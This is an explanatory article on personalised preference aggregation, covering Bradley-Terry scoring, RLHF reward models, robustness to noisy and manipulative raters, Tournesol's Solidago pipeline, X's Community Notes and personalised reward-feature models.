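# Personalised preference aggregation: adapting pooled human judgments to individual users without losing robustness

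## What pooled ratings are and what can go wrong with them

Personalised preference aggregation combines many people's ratings into scores that differ from one user to another. Video sites, social networks and chatbot developers all collect ratings from large numbers of people and must decide what to do when they disagree. A site can compute one ranking for everyone or a different one for each user. A personal ranking can suit someone whose preferences are far from the average, but it is based on less data and changes what a dishonest rater can achieve. Research on this draws on statistics, machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

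### From comparisons to scores

Personalised preference aggregation starts with a *judgment database*, a shared store of many people's ratings or comparisons, each labelled by rater. The label makes personalisation possible and requires little information about the rater. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) need only a non-identifying number for each rater to adapt a chatbot's answers to individuals.

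Many such databases hold comparisons ("this video is better than that one") rather than marks out of ten, because people use scales differently. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos, gives the example of a mathematics video whose reviewers are all extremely rigorous. With absolute marks, it could get a worse reliability score than a video on another topic with easygoing reviewers. Comparisons avoid this because each person applies the same standard to both items.

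The usual tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the core of it in 1929, and the Elo ratings of chess players grew from the same ideas, as Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) recount in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. The model gives every item a score *s* and assumes that the probability of choosing item *a* over item *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

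P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives odds of *e* to 1, or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Suppose three in four raters prefer video A to video B, and three in four prefer B to C. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so each gap in score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If C scores 0, then B scores 1.1 and A scores 2.2. The gap of 2.2 between A and C gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared the two. This lets the model produce a complete ranking from few comparisons, but it relies on the strong assumption that the gaps add up in this way. If C has a devoted following that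 never much liked A, the 90% may be badly wrong.

Each video in a finite list can have its own score, but a chatbot can produce an endless variety of answers, so developers train a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to score any answer an AI system might produce, including answers nobody has rated. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, people rank sample answers. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people have judged the same answer. Third, they train the reward model on the result. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

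A *shared score* is the single score that an item, such as a video or an answer, receives for everyone, computed from all raters. A *personal score* is the item's score for one user. Standard reward models produce shared scores. They treat raters as interchangeable and disagreement as noise around a common truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

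Pooling still produces a shared score when raters genuinely disagree. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, in the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer would win against a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 49 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority puts X first, but X wins only 51% of its comparisons against each rival. Y wins 49% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 74.5%, so the model ranks Y first. This may well be a sensible compromise, but it is a voting rule, and developers who think they are only estimating quality have adopted it without choosing it. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

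### Taste and judgment

Whether a compromise makes sense depends on what people were rating. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, preferences are idiosyncratic, and the aim of voting is to find an option that serves the group's combined welfare. In the second, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality.

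A rating can be a report of taste or a judgment about a common matter. If one person prefers a jazz recording to a metal one and a neighbour has the opposite preference, neither is mistaken. But if they disagree about whether a video about vaccines misleads its viewers, one of them is wrong.

When users' tastes differ, pooling their ratings inevitably leaves some of them dissatisfied. Barreto and colleagues imagine a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of users prefer one and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. More data does not help, because the system already has the exact percentages.

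When raters judge the same matter, collecting more ratings can help a great deal. The classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each rater has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the raters' errors are independent. Then the majority is more reliable than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

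Both premises can fail. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. And where everyone copies a few opinion leaders, List notes in *Social Choice Theory*, the crowd is no more reliable than a small number of independent people. Voting in secret does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can have common causes. Raters who have never met may still have seen the same misleading report, and will then tend to err together. A large crowd can therefore be confidently wrong. The entry defends the modest claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones, but rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible.

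Adding raters brings no such gain on questions of taste. A bigger crowd measures average taste more exactly, but that average may match no individual's taste. System designers have trouble separating the two kinds of rating because a single click often mixes them. A person who prefers one chatbot answer to another may like its tone, or may have noticed an error in the other. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and treating each according to what it measures. For an objective fact, Condorcet's argument may justify taking the majority verdict. For a community's standards of offensiveness, the spread of opinion is itself the fact to record. Another possibility Coyne raises is that raters act as a kind of small legislature with authority to settle what a system should do, and their votes count because of whom they represent rather than what they know.

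### Noise, manipulation and fake accounts

The most common defect in a judgment database is unintentional noise, which includes misclicks, lapses of attention and answers with no preference behind them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in two datasets of ratings of AI output. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Evenly balanced noise would largely have cancelled out, so collecting many ratings won't necessarily remove the effect of noise. Personalisation is affected too, because a personal score for someone without stable preferences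 would only reflect this noise.

Other defects are deliberate. *Poisoning* means feeding false ratings into a database to change its output, and people do it with different aims. A *Byzantine rater*, a term from distributed computing, may behave in any way, including the most harmful. A *strategic rater* has real preferences but misreports them when that moves the result in their favour. Either may also use a *fake-account attack*, or Sybil attack, in which one person acts through many accounts. Hoang and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 6 billion fake accounts in one year.

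The damage a false rating does depends on the rule that combines the ratings. Suppose nine honest raters give an item the scores 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 4.3 and the median, the middle value, is 4. If a tenth rater enters 1000, the mean rises to 103.9 and the median to 4.5. A rule has *bounded influence* if no single rater can move the result by more than a fixed amount, however extreme the rating. The mean lacks this property when scores have no upper limit. With these nine honest scores, no tenth score can shift the median by more than half a point.

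The median protects less well against manipulation when honest people are far apart. If five raters give a 0 and five give a 10, the median is 5, and one more vote at either end moves it to 0 or 10. This suggests that vulnerability to manipulation is connected to *heterogeneity*, the degree to which honest people's true preferences differ.

If raters are strategic, a rule should be *strategyproof* as well as limit each rater's influence. A rule is strategyproof if no rater gains by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Suppose the honest rater who gave a 6 wants the overall result to be 6. Under the mean, that rater can report 21 instead, which makes the mean of the nine scores exactly 6. Under the median, the result stays at 4 whatever that rater reports. More generally, a rater above the median changes nothing by exaggerating upwards, and reporting a score below the median can only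 move the result further from what they want.

Strategyproofness is hard to obtain in general without serving the group badly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in one existing method for learning from diverse raters, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, ruin the result almost completely by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about. The paper also proves that any fully strategyproof method with *k* raters delivers, in the worst case, no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which says that a strategyproof rule for unrestricted preferences must either always obey one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The theorem doesn't apply to the median of a list of numbers, because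 preferences there are restricted so that everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own number. The paper's own method also relies on restricted preferences. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a median across raters, which is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions about which behaviours the AI system can choose.

The broader aim is *robustness*, which means that a limited share of bad ratings, from whatever source, changes a rule's output only a little. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) examines whether a voting rule can recover the true ranking accurately and efficiently while resisting a large group of colluding voters. No calculation can correct for a database in which most of the sources are malicious. This is why fake accounts are so dangerous, since limiting each account's influence does little if one person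 can open a thousand of them.

Limiting how much one comparison can change the scores also does not guarantee a stable ranking. Fageot and colleagues prove that in a broad family of Bradley-Terry models, with a mild pull of all scores towards zero, one extra comparison has only a bounded effect on every score. But a tiny change in score can swap two items that are nearly level. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots and a Bradley-Terry model ranks the chatbots. Deleting 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change which chatbot came first. Huang and colleagues picked the most damaging votes to delete, so random losses would do far less harm, though an attacker would also choose deliberately.

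### The user with few ratings

Most users have given too few ratings to be modelled alone, a problem called *cold start*. Hoang and colleagues found that on Tournesol a few contributors supplied most of the ratings and the majority supplied very few. If someone has made only one comparison, preferring A to B, the plain Bradley-Terry model has almost no information about them. A wider gap between the scores of A and B always makes that choice more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Pulling the scores towards zero makes the gap finite, but it adds no information about the user's preferences among the thousands of items they have never compared.

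The missing information has to come from other people, and other people's ratings carry two risks. The raters may be honest but unlike the user, in which case their data makes the personal score worse. Or they may be dishonest, in which case borrowing from them gives them a way to reach the user. Relying on others less reduces both dangers and leaves more noise. Five positions on how far to personalise answer this dilemma differently:

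1. Everyone should see the same ranking, computed from all raters by a rule that resists manipulation.
2. Each person should have a separate model, built from that person's own ratings.
3. Each person should have a personal score that starts from the shared score and moves away from it as their own ratings accumulate, a method called partial pooling.
4. Each person should choose whose judgments count in their own ranking.
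5. Systems should personalise freely in matters of taste, but only within limits that are the same for everyone.

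## The case for one shared ranking

The case for showing everyone the same ranking is most convincing when raters judge what would be good for the public. Tournesol, a video-rating platform, asks contributors which of two videos they would recommend widely, rather than which they enjoyed more. Someone who loves marble racing can still answer that a lecture on antibiotic resistance deserves a larger audience. Because the question is about what would benefit the public as a whole, giving each viewer a separate answer would defeat the purpose of asking it.

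A shared ranking is also easier to audit. If everyone sees the same list, anyone with the data and the code can recompute it and find out why a video ranked first. With personal rankings, an auditor would have to repeat this for every user, and users would struggle to notice a fault because their lists are expected to differ. A shared score should also resist capture, because a small group has to outweigh everyone else. But this depends heavily on the rule that combines the ratings, as two working systems show, Tournesol and Community Notes (the fact-checking feature of the social network X).

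### How Tournesol collects judgments

Tournesol's contributors choose two videos to compare and answer with a slider, which records the direction and strength of their preference. By default, they judge only which video should be recommended widely. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity and entertainment value. Hoang and colleagues expect most contributors to read only a criterion's name and not its definition, so different people may interpret the same criterion somewhat differently. Ratings go into a public database unless contributors keep them private.

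Tournesol checks email addresses to hinder fake accounts. An address at the World Health Organization counts as good evidence of a distinct person, but a Gmail address does not, because anybody can open many Gmail accounts. This rule on its own would shut out most of the public, so users can also vouch for one another.

### Trust and voting rights

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has turned these comparisons into scores since September 2023. The software assigns trust to users, converts trust into voting rights, estimates each user's preferences, puts all users' scores on a common scale, combines them, and converts the result for display.

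Users with a verified address start with a trust of 1 and everyone else starts at 0. This starting list is the same for everybody, unlike in systems that compute trust from each user's own standpoint. Vouches then pass trust along:

trust of *v* = min(1, starting trust of *v* + 0.8 × Σ (trust of *u*) / (5 + *n*_u))

The sum runs over the users *u* who vouch for *v*, and *n*_u is the number of people *u* vouches for. The 5 stands for five imaginary people every user automatically vouches for. Without it, a user's second vouch would halve the value of the first, and people would be reluctant to vouch at all. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.8/6, or about 0.13.

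Someone who vouches for a thousand fake accounts gives them a combined trust of just under 0.8. Those accounts can vouch for a second layer of fakes, but each layer receives at most 80% of the trust of the one before, so the total cannot exceed 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4. Hoang and colleagues prove more generally that one user's vouches can change the combined trust of all users by at most four times that user's own trust. A hacked address at a trusted domain can therefore add at most four votes' worth of trust. This limit holds however many accounts the hacker opens, but four votes are a lot on a video that only ten people have rated.

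If only trusted users could vote, many contributors would have no influence, and Tournesol's users objected to that. Solidago therefore gives users with little trust a minimum voting right on each video, chosen so that the extra votes total at most 2 plus 10% of the combined trust of the video's raters. Nobody gets more than one full vote, and a private rating counts half as much as a public one. Suppose 30 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust publicly rate a video. The extra votes are limited to 2 + 3 = 5, so each untrusted user gets 0.05 of a vote. If 900 more untrusted accounts rate the video, each untrusted user gets 0.005 of a vote, and their total is still 5.

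### Putting users on a common scale

Solidago next estimates a score for every video a user has compared, using a generalised Bradley-Terry model that accepts slider positions as well as plain wins and losses. The model is monotone, meaning that a comparison in a video's favour never lowers that video's score. This helps with auditing because contributors can check that their ratings had the intended effect. Tournesol's 2021 version instead fitted personal and shared scores together, with a loss function from a framework called Licchavi.

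Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that many preference models in use, including language models, lack this property. Suppose a model scores videos by multiplying one feature by a learned weight, and the feature is 1 for video A and 2 for video B. When a user prefers A, the model lowers the weight because this reduces B's score twice as much as A's, but A's score still falls. Solidago's model avoids this problem but learns nothing about videos the user has not compared. Fageot and colleagues show that a model can share information between videos on the same channel and remain monotone.

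Users with identical preferences can still produce different scores, because they use different scales and rate different videos. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. In one of its examples, everyone agrees that four videos deserve scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the users rate only the first three videos and give them −3, −2 and 0. The other half rate only the last three and give them 0, 4 and 6. The plain averages are −3, −1, 2 and 6. These averages keep the videos in the right order, but the gap between the last two is now twice the gap between the first two, although everyone thinks the gaps are equal. With other scales, the order could change too.

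The Mehestan algorithm uses the videos that both groups rated. The gap between the second and third videos is 2 for the first group and 4 for the second, so doubling the first group's scores puts both groups on the same scale. Adding 4 then aligns the two sets of scores. The combined scores are −2, 0, 4 and 6, which have the right proportions.

A dishonest user could report ratings that imply an absurd conversion factor, so Mehestan limits how far any one person can shift another's scale. The final scores need a similar limit. An ordinary median works when many honest people have rated a video, but if a dishonest user is the only rater, the median is whatever that user enters. Allouah and colleagues instead choose the score *z* that minimises

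*z*² / (2*L*) + Σ |*z* − θ_n|

where the θ_n are the users' scores. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each rater can move it by at most *L*. With *L* = 0.1, a lone rater cannot lift a video above 0.1, even by giving it a million.

This protection requires more participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if users have enough videos in common and each video has at least (8/*L*) × (largest gap/smallest gap)² raters. For the four videos above and *L* = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per video. Fewer can suffice in practice, and Mehestan did well in simulations with 150 voters. On the sparsest data, though, it did worse than rescaling each user separately, because too few users had rated the same things. Solidago addresses this by using the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1 as a reference and fitting everyone else to them.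 This is faster and more accurate, but it gives those 100 people extra influence over the scale.

### From many scores to one

Solidago combines the scores with a version of the same formula that targets the 20th percentile instead of the median. Roughly, a video does well only if raters with 80% of the voting rights think it should. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favour consensus over videos that half the community loves and half hates. When they varied the percentile on 484 heavily rated videos, the ones that fell furthest in rank were political or covered polarising subjects such as eating meat.

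Finally, Solidago converts each score *x* to 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), which lies between −100 and 100. Tournesol recommends a video only if the result is at least 20. With *L* = 0.1, two full votes can raise *x* to 0.2 at most, which gives 19.6, so at least three people have to rate the video. A crowd of fake accounts also can't get a video recommended if no trusted user has rated it, because the accounts have only two votes to share.

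Burying a video is easier than promoting one, because raters with slightly more than a fifth of the voting rights can pull down the 20th percentile. If a video has ten fully trusted raters, untrusted accounts can hold 3 of the 13 votes, or 23%, which is enough to bury it even if all ten trusted raters admire it. With 30 trusted raters, untrusted accounts can hold 5 of 35 votes, or 14%, which is not enough. Tournesol's settings therefore protect well against unwanted promotion but rather poorly against suppression of videos with few raters.

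Hoang and colleagues tested the pipeline on simulated communities of 30 users, in which attackers judged everything the opposite way to the honest users' rough consensus. With a tight limit on influence, the scores stayed positively correlated with the truth even when attackers seem to have been the majority. (The published sentence has "a majority of trustworthy users", which must be a slip.) Looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were honest. But the test was easy, because every user with a verified address was honest and attackers vouched only for each other, so they never gained any trust. A serious attacker would try to hack or recruit trusted users.

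By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users of the real platform had made over 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. There is no true ranking to check the results against, so the evidence that Solidago improved them is that several active users said so. Hoang and colleagues suspect that contributors are far from representative of the public. They considered giving more weight to under-represented groups, but this would reward attackers for pretending to belong to those groups.

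### Agreement across viewpoints

In X's Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post for everyone if enough people with different points of view find it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the data so that outsiders can audit them.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. It predicts whether user *u* will rate note *n* as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0):

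predicted rating = μ + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u × *f*_n

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, and *i*_u is how lenient this rater is. The viewpoint factors *f*_u and *f*_n place the rater and the note on a single axis. The model infers this axis from rating patterns, without data on anyone's politics. If raters at one end like a note and raters at the other end dislike it, the product *f*_u × *f*_n accounts for the difference, and the note's own term *i*_n stays small. *i*_n rises when raters at both ends like the note, because viewpoint cannot explain their agreement. The fitting procedure penalises large values of μ, *i*_u and *i*_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes what it can to viewpoint first. A note counts as helpful if *i*_n reaches 0.40.

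Recommender systems normally use the same model to predict what each person would like to see. Community Notes keeps only *i*_n, using its model of individuals to produce a better shared score.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter (now X), tested the notes in surveys of its users. People who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes that won an 84% supermajority of ratings. Twitter had used that survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41% is probably an overestimate. On the live site, people who saw notes liked or shared the posts 25–34% less.

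### Suppression and delay

Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it hard for one camp to publish its own notes, but it also lets a camp block notes it dislikes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. Bad raters could be enough to wreck the results if they made up 5–20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated raters could completely suppress helpful notes with a particular slant while leaving other notes largely unaffected.

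Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note gained helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other such appeals.

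*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can also fake agreement across party lines, and notes that nobody has formally established what ranking by agreement across viewpoints guarantees. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that the design itself is flawed, because correct notes on the most divisive posts are the least likely to win support from both sides.

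Agreement also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that helpful notes gained that status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written, but that a post's first helpful note came a median of 15.3 hours after the post itself. By then, most of a misleading post's audience may have already seen it. Most notes never reach helpful status. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never collected enough ratings for a verdict, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% of all proposed notes are visible on X.

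The shortage of raters is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose by 59% and ratings per note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The total number of ratings therefore barely changed.

X began piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after public criticism of delays, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews moderation decisions at Meta. Since late 2025 X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main algorithm has assessed them. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing a note as soon as it has the kind of support that was enough for earlier notes. Either approach should save time. But if fewer ratings can decide whether a note is published, an organised group needs fewer people to change the outcome,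 unless another safeguard compensates.

### People the shared score overrules

Even a perfectly secure shared score can fail minorities. A video in Breton may be worth recommending to every Breton speaker and almost nobody else, but a single score for all of France would rank it very low.

One reply is to share the scores on each criterion and let users choose the weights. Each user then gets a personal ranking, but anyone can still audit the scores behind it. Suppose video A scores 60 for reliability and 10 for entertainment, and video B scores 20 and 70. With equal weights, B ranks above A by 45 to 35. For a user who puts 80% of the weight on reliability, A ranks above B by 50 to 30.

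Reweighting the criteria helps people who disagree about which qualities matter, but not people who disagree about which videos have them. If video B scores higher than video A on every criterion, no positive weights will put A first, however strongly a minority believes that the majority has misjudged both. Tournesol's extra criteria are also optional, so they have less data than the main score. Reweighting doesn't help Breton speakers either, unless one of the criteria captures what they need.

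Another reply is to rank items only where enough people agree. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort items into tiers without ordering the items within a tier. The user of the method sets a dissent parameter τ, below one half, which is the largest share of raters that any comparison between tiers may overrule. If more than that share rate item *i* at least as high as item *j*, the algorithm may not place *j* above *i*. If the reverse is also true, the two items must share a tier, as must any group of items whose constraints form a loop.

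An ordinary ranking can hide a lot of disagreement. When 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, they did not all agree on any pair, and a complete ranking was possible only if up to 48% of them could disagree with any one comparison. The tiers were also stable, with no comparison reversing in any of five datasets when Kadekodi and colleagues dropped or flipped 10% of individual preferences.

They also trained models to detect toxic chatbot conversations, using labels from five people, and checked the predictions against the opinions of 118 others. Selective aggregation gave an average error of 39.9%, against 44.5% with a version of the Borda count. Random guessing would give 50%, so no method of combining the five labels represented the other 118 people well.

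Declaring a tie between the Breton video and a French one avoids overruling Breton speakers, but it doesn't help them find the Breton video, and a website still has to put one of the two first on the page. A minority smaller than τ can lose every comparison, and lowering τ to protect it creates more ties.

The method also has difficulty with sparse data because it treats a missing preference as indifference, to be safe against later surprises. If only ten of Tournesol's 10,000 users have compared two videos, the other 99.9% count as indifferent and the videos must share a tier. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that on large, sparse datasets the whole ranking may collapse into a single tier.

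## The case for a separate model of each person

A separate model for each person could rank the Breton video near the top for Breton speakers without recommending it to everyone else. Barreto and colleagues' 51/49 example shows how many people a single answer can disappoint, and they express the general argument as an inequality.

### Choosing with and without knowing the user

Let *z* be the probability that a particular user prefers answer A to answer B. A system that doesn't know who is asking can do no better than give everyone the answer with more support on average. A system that knows the user can give the answer this user is more likely to prefer. Averaged over all users (E), knowing the user never hurts:

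E[max(*z*, 1 − *z*)] ≥ max(E[*z*], 1 − E[*z*])

The left side is the success rate when a system chooses an answer for each user, and the right side is the rate when it gives everyone the same answer. Suppose half the users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Average support for A is 50%, so any single answer satisfies 50% of users, while personal choices satisfy 90%. In the 51/49 example, where everyone has a definite preference, personal choices raise the rate from 51% to 100%.

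Modelling each person separately helps only when people favour different options. If half the users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6, their preferences differ a good deal, but A is still the best choice for everyone. Shared and personal choices therefore both satisfy users' preferences 75% of the time.

The inequality also assumes that each user's *z* is known, but in practice the system has to estimate it. Suppose the estimate is wrong for one user in four, and those users get the wrong answer. In the first example, personal choices then satisfy 70% of users, which is still well above 50%. In the second, they satisfy 62.5%, which is fewer than the shared choice would satisfy. The case for separate models therefore depends on how well a system can learn people's preferences from the few comparisons they are willing to make.

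### From tables of ratings to shared features

No single user will supply as many comparisons as an ordinary reward model needs. Methods for personalising chatbots therefore share most of the model among users and keep only a small part of it personal. This idea comes from *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's ratings from those of other people. The term dates from 1992, when researchers at Xerox PARC used it for a system that filtered email using other readers' reactions.

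A common form of collaborative filtering starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each user rates only a tiny fraction of the items. The method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. The numbers are chosen so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, entry by entry, and adding the results reproduces the known ratings. The same calculation then fills in the empty cells. With a million users and 10,000 films, the table has 10 billion cells, but 20 numbers per user and per film come to only about 20 million. The viewpoint factors in Community Notes come from this method, with a single number for each rater and each note.

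Collaborative filtering in this form computes an item's numbers from people's ratings of it, so it cannot score an answer that a chatbot has just written. Barreto and colleagues' *reward-feature model* avoids this problem by using a neural network to compute the numbers from the text.

### The reward-feature model

The network turns a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into *d* numbers, the reward features φ₁ to φ_d, which are the same for everyone. Each user *h* has a list of *d* weights, and the user's personal score for the answer is the weighted sum of its features:

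score for *h* = w₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + w₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + w_dφ_d(*x*, *y*)

The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to personal scores just as it does to shared ones.

Suppose answers are scored on two features, brevity and detail. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 1 for detail, and answer B scores 1 and 3. One user weights brevity at 2 and detail at 0.5, so A gets 4.5 and B gets 3.5. Another weights both at 1, so A gets 3 and B gets 4. The model gives the first user a 73% chance of preferring A and the second a 27% chance. Both users like brevity and detail, but they rank the answers in opposite ways.

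Training has two stages. In the first, the developers fit the features and all the raters' weights together to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. They don't specify the features in advance, so the network learns whichever properties of the text help explain the raters' choices, and these need not match anything a person would name. Features that mixed brevity and detail differently would give exactly the same predictions if the weights were changed to match.

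In the second stage, a new user compares some pairs of answers, and the system fits that user's weights while keeping the features fixed. This is an ordinary logistic regression, in which the inputs are the differences between the two answers' features and the coefficients are the weights. Statisticians understand this problem well, and the fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the network is a language model with two billion parameters, but the main version of the method has 32 features, so adapting it to a new user means fitting only 32 weights.

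Each comparison narrows the range of likely weights. If a new user prefers A to B in the example above, their weight on brevity is probably more than twice their weight on detail, since A scores 1 higher on brevity and 2 lower on detail. If they also prefer an answer that scores 1 on brevity and 3 on detail to one that scores 2 and 0, their weight on brevity is probably less than three times their weight on detail. After two choices, the ratio probably lies between 2 and 3. With 32 features there are far more weights to estimate, and real users do not always choose consistently.

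The same procedure can track a user's changing preferences, because the system can refit the weights whenever new comparisons arrive. Barreto and colleagues add that one person can be treated as more than one "user". Someone might have one set of weights for the office and another for home.

### Many raters or many ratings

The features have to work for people who were not among the original raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error across the whole population. If *m* raters make *n* comparisons each and *m* is large, the bound for a given model is roughly

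√[ (2*g* / *m*) × (*W* / *n* + *B*) ]

Here *g* depends on how much confidence the developers want in the bound. *W* is how much the model's error varies across one person's comparisons, and *B* is how much its average error varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from each rater shrinks only the term with *W*, so with a fixed group of raters, some uncertainty remains however many comparisons each one makes.

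A developer who can collect 10,000 comparisons should therefore spread them across many raters. If *W* is four times *B*, 10,000 raters with one comparison each give a bound about four and a half times smaller than 100 raters with 100 each. Barreto and colleagues note that recruiting so many people is not always feasible.

There is another reason not to follow this advice to its limit. If every rater made only one comparison, almost any set of features would fit the data, because some choice of weights would explain each rater's single decision perfectly. Raters have to make several comparisons each before their choices can show that one set of features is better than another.

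The theory also implies that separate models are a waste when everyone has the same preferences. Telling people apart then brings no benefit, and a model that can do so will generally need more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users, whose preferences they could control. They took pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset called UltraFeedback and measured 13 features of each answer. Every simulated user either liked or disliked each feature, with equal strength, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. In the standard setting, the chance of liking a feature was 70%, so two users disagreed about a given feature 42% of the time. The reward-feature model learned its own features from the choices of 60 raters, without access to the 13 that determined those choices. The researchers then adapted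 it to 500 new users.

A shared model predicted the new users' choices with 62.6% accuracy. The reward-feature model was less accurate than the shared model after one comparison per user (54.8%) and after five (58.9%), but it reached 70.5% after ten, 76.6% after thirty and 79.0% after ninety.

Knowing who made each comparison during training was essential. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary shared model and then refitted only its final layer to each new user. With ten comparisons, its accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as with no adaptation. This is probably because when raters with opposite tastes are treated as one person, their choices cancel out and the network never learns the features on which they differ. In an earlier version of the paper, which used raters in six pairs of opposites, the shared model's accuracy fell to chance.

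The advantage of the reward-feature model grew with the number of raters and with how much they differed, as the theory predicts. The earlier version also tested whether a better personal score leads to better answers. For each prompt, the shared model and the personal model each picked one of 40 candidate answers. One simulated user would have preferred the personal model's pick 66% of the time, excluding ties.

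These users suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of a few features and they never misclick or change their minds. Barreto and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, with eight publicly available reward models standing in for people. They trained on seven of these and adapted to the eighth. In the earlier version, the personal model matched or beat the shared one when it had enough examples. But the researchers had first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the eight disagreed with the majority, which left only pairs where personalisation had room to help.

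### Inferring a user in one pass

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, also describes a new user from a few comparisons, but it skips the fitting step. It trains a second network, an encoder, to turn a user's comparisons into a *latent variable*, a list of numbers that summarises the user. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. All users share both networks, and only the list is specific to each user. Because the encoder is trained on many users, it can summarise a new one immediately.

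The latent variable is a probability distribution over possible summaries, so it can in principle represent uncertainty about a user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, argue that VPL represents this uncertainty poorly when data are scarce, because it infers each user's summary in isolation. VPL is then prone to *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder gives nearly everyone the same summary and the scores are no longer personalised.

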